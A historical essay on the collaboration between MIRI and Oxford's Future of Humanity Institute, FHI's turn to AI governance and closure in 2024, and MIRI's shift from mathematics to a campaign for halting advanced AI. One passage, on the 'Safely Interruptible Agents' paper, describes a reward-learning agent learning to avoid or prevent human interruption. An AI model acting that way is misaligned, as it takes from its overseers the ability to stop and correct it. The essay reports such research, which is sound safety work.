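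The division of labor looks almost reversed in the list of participants. Oxford's philosophers and strategists were advising on technical research, and the only person with a MIRI affiliation was Grace, a strategist who specialized in forecasting. Bostrom, Beckstead and Ord attended for FHI, and Dewey for its sister program on future technology. Owen Cotton-Barratt came from CEA, Mark Gubrud from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Christiano from Berkeley.

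This was a sensible use of their time, because choosing technical problems requires a view of how AI is likely to develop. For instance, if one project will probably pull far ahead of the others, making sure its AI can rewrite itself safely matters more than getting several AIs to cooperate. FHI didn't specify in its short notice which suggestions MIRI adopted, so the workshop is good evidence of consultation but weak evidence that Oxford shaped the agenda.

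### The meetings of 2016

Two years later the exchanges were larger. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop called "The Control Problem in AI", but it does not describe the sessions or any results. MIRI's research team had three people in June 2015, with a fourth due that August, so even after further hiring the ten visitors were probably a large part of the organization.

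The institutes then jointly hosted a colloquium in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended its talks and four workshops, and MIRI lists FHI as a participating institution at all four.

The first workshop was about transparency, or how to make an AI's workings easier to understand without making it less capable. The second was about robustness, including how to make systems fail gracefully and ensure that people notice when they fail. The third dealt with getting an AI to do what people mean when their instructions say something slightly different. The last considered agents that have to take account of their own effects on the world and on one another, the topic closest to MIRI's earlier work on decision theory and cooperation.

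### Papers from the shared work

Several papers came out of these connections. Armstrong and MIRI researchers wrote one on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. Leike wrote another, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein. It concerns players in a repeated game who try to learn each other's strategies.

Each player starts with a set of strategies that the other might be using and rules them out as play goes on. This works only if the set contains the other player's actual strategy, the "grain of truth". But the best response to a large set of possible strategies is usually too complicated to belong to the set. If both players reason in the same way, each ends up using a strategy that the other never considered.

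Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which predicts what a program will do even if the program consults the oracle about its own behavior. A program might ask for the prediction and then do the opposite, so the oracle sometimes has to answer at random, with odds that keep its answers consistent. Participants in MIRI's first workshop had avoided paradox in much the same way in 2012, by replacing truth with probability. No computer could run the oracle exactly, so the three researchers proved that a consistent solution exists but gave no practical way to use it.

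The Future of Humanity Institute presented this paper as part of its technical research for 2016, which gave FHI a generous share of the credit. Both of Leike's coauthors were at MIRI, and he had probably done much of the work before FHI hired him, since he won the best student paper award for a different paper at the same conference. Still, the paper is a clear case of researchers with posts at the two institutes working on the same mathematics.

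FHI's other main technical result that year, "Safely Interruptible Agents", owed more to DeepMind. Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau considered systems that learn from rewards but sometimes need to be stopped by people. For example, if a delivery robot's owner halts it whenever it is about to cross a busy road, it receives less reward on those routes and may learn to avoid them, or to avoid its owner. The paper studied how to make such an agent learn as if the interruptions would not happen again, so that it gains no reason to prevent them. Armstrong's utility indifference had a similar aim six years earlier, but the new paper applied to learning algorithms that engineers actually used.

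By then, researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week. Sandberg writes that FHI's staff began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

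## How the two agendas changed after 2014

FHI could afford to take part in AI research because *Superintelligence* had made it much easier to raise money. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from FLI's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was about 19 times FHI's 2014 budget of about £700,000.

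Open Philanthropy also let FHI choose how to spend its money. In 2012 Armstrong had predicted that FHI would do more work on AI risk if it had unrestricted funds. He was right, though much of the new work was in politics and law rather than the technical problems he studied.

### Oxford turns to governance

One early project was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Some accounts say it began in 2015, but Sandberg gives 2016. The earlier date probably refers to the FLI grants and the later one to the start of the centre's work.

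In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team. Sandberg explains that technical research no longer seemed sufficient, because even if someone worked out how to make AI safe, companies and governments would still have to build and use it safely.

Dafoe published a research agenda in 2018. FHI's researchers wrote about malicious uses of AI, China's AI capabilities and the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. They also proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would share extraordinary profits widely. Most of this work fits MIRI's old definition of strategic research, because it concerns what people can do now to improve the outcome.

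Sandberg begins his account of FHI's governance research with "Racing to the Precipice", the paper on AI races that Shulman had worked on at MIRI, so the subject had some roots there. But Sandberg does not say that FHI took it up because MIRI had left it.

FHI continued to do technical research alongside its work on governance. According to Ough, Evans and two research scholars helped create a widely used test of whether AI systems give truthful answers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), FHI's Eric Drexler argued that people could often use many separate AI services instead of an AI agent with its own goals, and that this would be closer to how engineers and companies work. If Drexler was right, much of MIRI's mathematics was about a kind of system that people might not need to build.

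### The closure of FHI

FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds, although the faculty later allowed some exceptions. FHI never spent much of the £13.3 million. In 2021 its governance program, the main group at FHI working on AI strategy, left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). FHI closed almost three years later.

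FHI's staff blamed the bureaucracy. They once counted 308 emails needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Former staff told Ough that they thought the freezes were meant to restrict their work.

Some of them also blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

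In January 2023 Bostrom published an email from 1996 in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence, and apologized for it. He had learned that someone else was about to release the email. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist.

Late that year, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Publicly, Oxford said only that it had considered the best structures for its research. Bostrom said he was told that the university lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part. The published explanations all concern administration, not the value of FHI's research on AI.

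### Who does strategy research now

No single organization has taken FHI's place. GovAI continues the governance research, and Toby Ord works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, where FHI was first based. Other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, is probably the closest to FHI in subject matter. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for research on AI-assisted coups, digital rights and space governance. Forethought had enough money for its basic budget only until mid-December 2026, so its finances were about as precarious as FHI's in 2013.

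Much larger organizations have also entered the field. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a paper by RAND, an American policy research organization, on how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage while the path to superintelligence is uncertain. RAND recommends keeping options open by investing now in AI safety, ways to verify international agreements and plans for responding to crises. Bostrom had asked whether the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and RAND asks what the United States should do about that possibility.

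The other organization now doing a good deal of this work is MIRI.

### MIRI adds engineering to its mathematics

MIRI continued its mathematics well beyond the one-year plan of 2013. It came to call this research Agent Foundations, and it now uses the name for its work from 2013 onward. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) described four areas: decision theory, how an agent can understand a world that it is part of, how to prevent an AI from creating internal processes with goals of their own, and delegation. Delegation included both trust in a successor and how an AI can learn what people value, the question Steinhardt had preferred in 2013.

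By then MIRI's leaders had become more worried that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon. They continued the mathematics but added research that involved writing software and running experiments. MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers in two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It thought engineers would be easier to recruit because they could implement other people's ideas, while its mathematicians had to work largely independently. This was a reasonable adjustment, given the trouble newcomers had had at the workshops.

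MIRI justified the plan with a piece of strategy research, reasoning backward from a good outcome.

1. People need a long, stable period in which to decide what kind of future they want.
2. They cannot have one while somebody might at any moment build an AI that causes a catastrophe. Someone must therefore end that danger first.
3. The likeliest way to do so is to use a limited AI for a small number of scientific and engineering tasks.
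4. The project that builds this AI needs a lead over its competitors, so that it can spend time on safety, and a thorough understanding of how the system works.
5. It is much more likely to have that understanding if researchers choose designs that people can understand from the start.

MIRI's own research addressed the fifth step. It did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions in the fourth.

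In 2013 Dai had asked for research on using an imperfect AI to prevent something worse, and Muehlhauser had said he was happy for FHI to do such research. By 2017 a similar idea was central to MIRI's plans, though MIRI wanted its limited AI to be reliably safe. MIRI presented the argument as its own and admitted that it had not yet written up much of its thinking in detail. It had largely left publishing strategy research to others, but it still did its own strategic thinking when it had to choose a direction.

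In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a reason to release them. It worried, as Dai had, that its research might help people build more capable AI. Secrecy made it easier to stop the work if it proved dangerous, but MIRI gave up the academic attention that had been one reason it chose mathematics.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, publishing its views on AI risk and debating them with other researchers. It continued to support Agent Foundations on a smaller scale but did not try to enlarge the team.

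### From research to a campaign

MIRI has dated its next change of direction to both 2023 and 2024. It began to focus on public communication in 2023, explained the new strategy in January 2024 and hired new teams during that year. It now put policy first, communications in support of policy second and research third. Its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (MIRI 2024).

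In its January 2024 update, MIRI gave two main reasons. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, before someone built an AI smarter than people. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

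Forecasts of when AI would arrive also mattered more than they had in 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew even the decade. MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate for human-level AI was nine years. One expected it to take 52 years, but most expected too little time for the slow theoretical work MIRI had once planned.

The campaign grew quickly. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's technical governance team studied how governments could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI, and in November it published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Its researchers took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and one spoke to a scientific board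 that advises the UN secretary-general.

MIRI (2025) gave donors a median budget for 2026 that shows how far it had moved from the plan of 2013.

| | Projected spending in 2026 | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | $3.2 million | Communications and some governance work |
| Research | $2.3 million | Mostly governance; a small amount of alignment research |
| Operations | $2.6 million | Running the organization |

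In 2013 MIRI planned to spend a minority of its research budget on strategy and to put much less effort into outreach. In 2026 outreach was the largest item, and most of MIRI's research was on questions it would once have called strategic.

Donors supported the change. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that it had raised $3.4 million, followed by $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also Open Philanthropy's main funder, so his money had also paid for much of FHI's expansion. During 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and wrote memos for policymakers. One memo, updated in October, collected Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation on AI.

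### Whether FHI's decline explains the reversal

MIRI took up outreach and strategy again as FHI was shrinking, which makes it tempting to conclude that MIRI stepped in to replace it.

| | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Starts the Governance of AI Program | Adds engineering to its mathematics |
| 2020 | Hiring and fundraising freeze | Calls its newer research largely a failure |
| 2021 | Governance program leaves Oxford | Looks for a new strategy |
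| 2023 | Faculty decides not to renew contracts | Makes public communication its priority |
| 2024 | Closes in April | Starts its governance program |

The dates are the only real evidence that FHI's decline influenced MIRI's new direction, and they don't fit very well. MIRI had changed course by the middle of 2023, months before the faculty's announcement about contracts. FHI's troubles were well advanced by then, but its governance researchers had moved to GovAI, which was doing well, and continued their work there. MIRI does not mention FHI when it gives its reasons for the change in its 2024 update, and neither Sandberg nor Ough connects the two events.

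MIRI saw a lack of people arguing for a global halt to AI development. In a discussion of the new leadership announced in MIRI (2023), a reader observed that until recently almost nobody had been putting MIRI's view to policymakers. A larger FHI would not necessarily have filled that gap, since FHI and GovAI studied many ways of governing AI and campaigning for a halt was not their purpose.

MIRI's staff also took up policy with some hesitation. In the same discussion, one of them called direct talks with policymakers "pretty far outside of our area of expertise", and another thought MIRI was unlikely to create a whole policy division. MIRI started the governance program the next year. The staff's hesitation suggests that MIRI had probably not planned to take over Oxford's work.

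The staff also gave new reasons for MIRI's earlier reluctance to do outreach. In 2013 and 2014 MIRI had pointed to the greater prestige of FHI and Cambridge. In 2023 a staff member recalled that people at MIRI had expected outsiders to dismiss or misunderstand them, and had given too much weight to the reactions of people in technology. They had also feared that talk of very powerful AI would make others hurry to build it. These recollections are weaker evidence than the plans because they came ten years later and at least some were secondhand. But the expectation of being dismissed fits MIRI's doubt in 2013 that more outreach would achieve much. If the fear of speeding up AI was also important, then MIRI left outreach to Oxford partly to avoid that risk, and FHI's prestige is a less complete explanation than it appeared at the time.

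### Later judgments of the 2013 choice

MIRI does not seem to have published a direct assessment of its decision to put mathematics before strategy. When Soares wrote "largely failed", he was referring to the research that began in 2017, not to that decision. MIRI has also made broader statements that include the earlier mathematics. In its 2024 update, it said that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". *About MIRI*, its history of itself, is harsher about the result, admitting that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency", but it also credits MIRI with a central role in building the field of alignment research.

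MIRI's most favorable judgment of its technical years is that they helped build the field. That credit is at least partly deserved, since the workshops and the published agenda brought new people to the subject. But FHI helped build the same field with a book, so the credit does not show that mathematics was a better choice than strategy.

MIRI also later gave conflicting accounts of its work before 2013. In its January 2024 update, it said that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. In 2025, it told donors that its main focus from 2000 until about 2022 had been technical research. Records from the time support the 2024 account. The 2025 account omits the turn to mathematics and the years of rationality training and conferences that preceded it.

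Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest implied criticism. According to a note in the 2024 update, both believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather first find ways to make people smarter, then have those people solve the problem. Muehlhauser's rough notes of September 2013 had touched on a related question, which, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, was more important than MIRI's priorities at the time suggested. But their view rests partly on how little progress the technical work made, which nobody could have known without trying it.

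In the same document, Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities. Thiergart thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. MIRI had cited comparative advantage in 2013 to justify doing less strategy and outreach. Thiergart's argument is more persuasive in one respect, because Thiergart identified government advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies as people who needed the research.

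In 2025, Wei Dai argued on LessWrong that the plan of around 2013, for a small team to build a Friendly AI that would transform the world, had been a bad one even given what people knew then, because such a team would face safety problems it could not recognize. He had told Muehlhauser something close to this at the time. His argument counts more against trying to build a Friendly AI than against studying the mathematics, which Muehlhauser had argued was worth doing even if MIRI never built anything.
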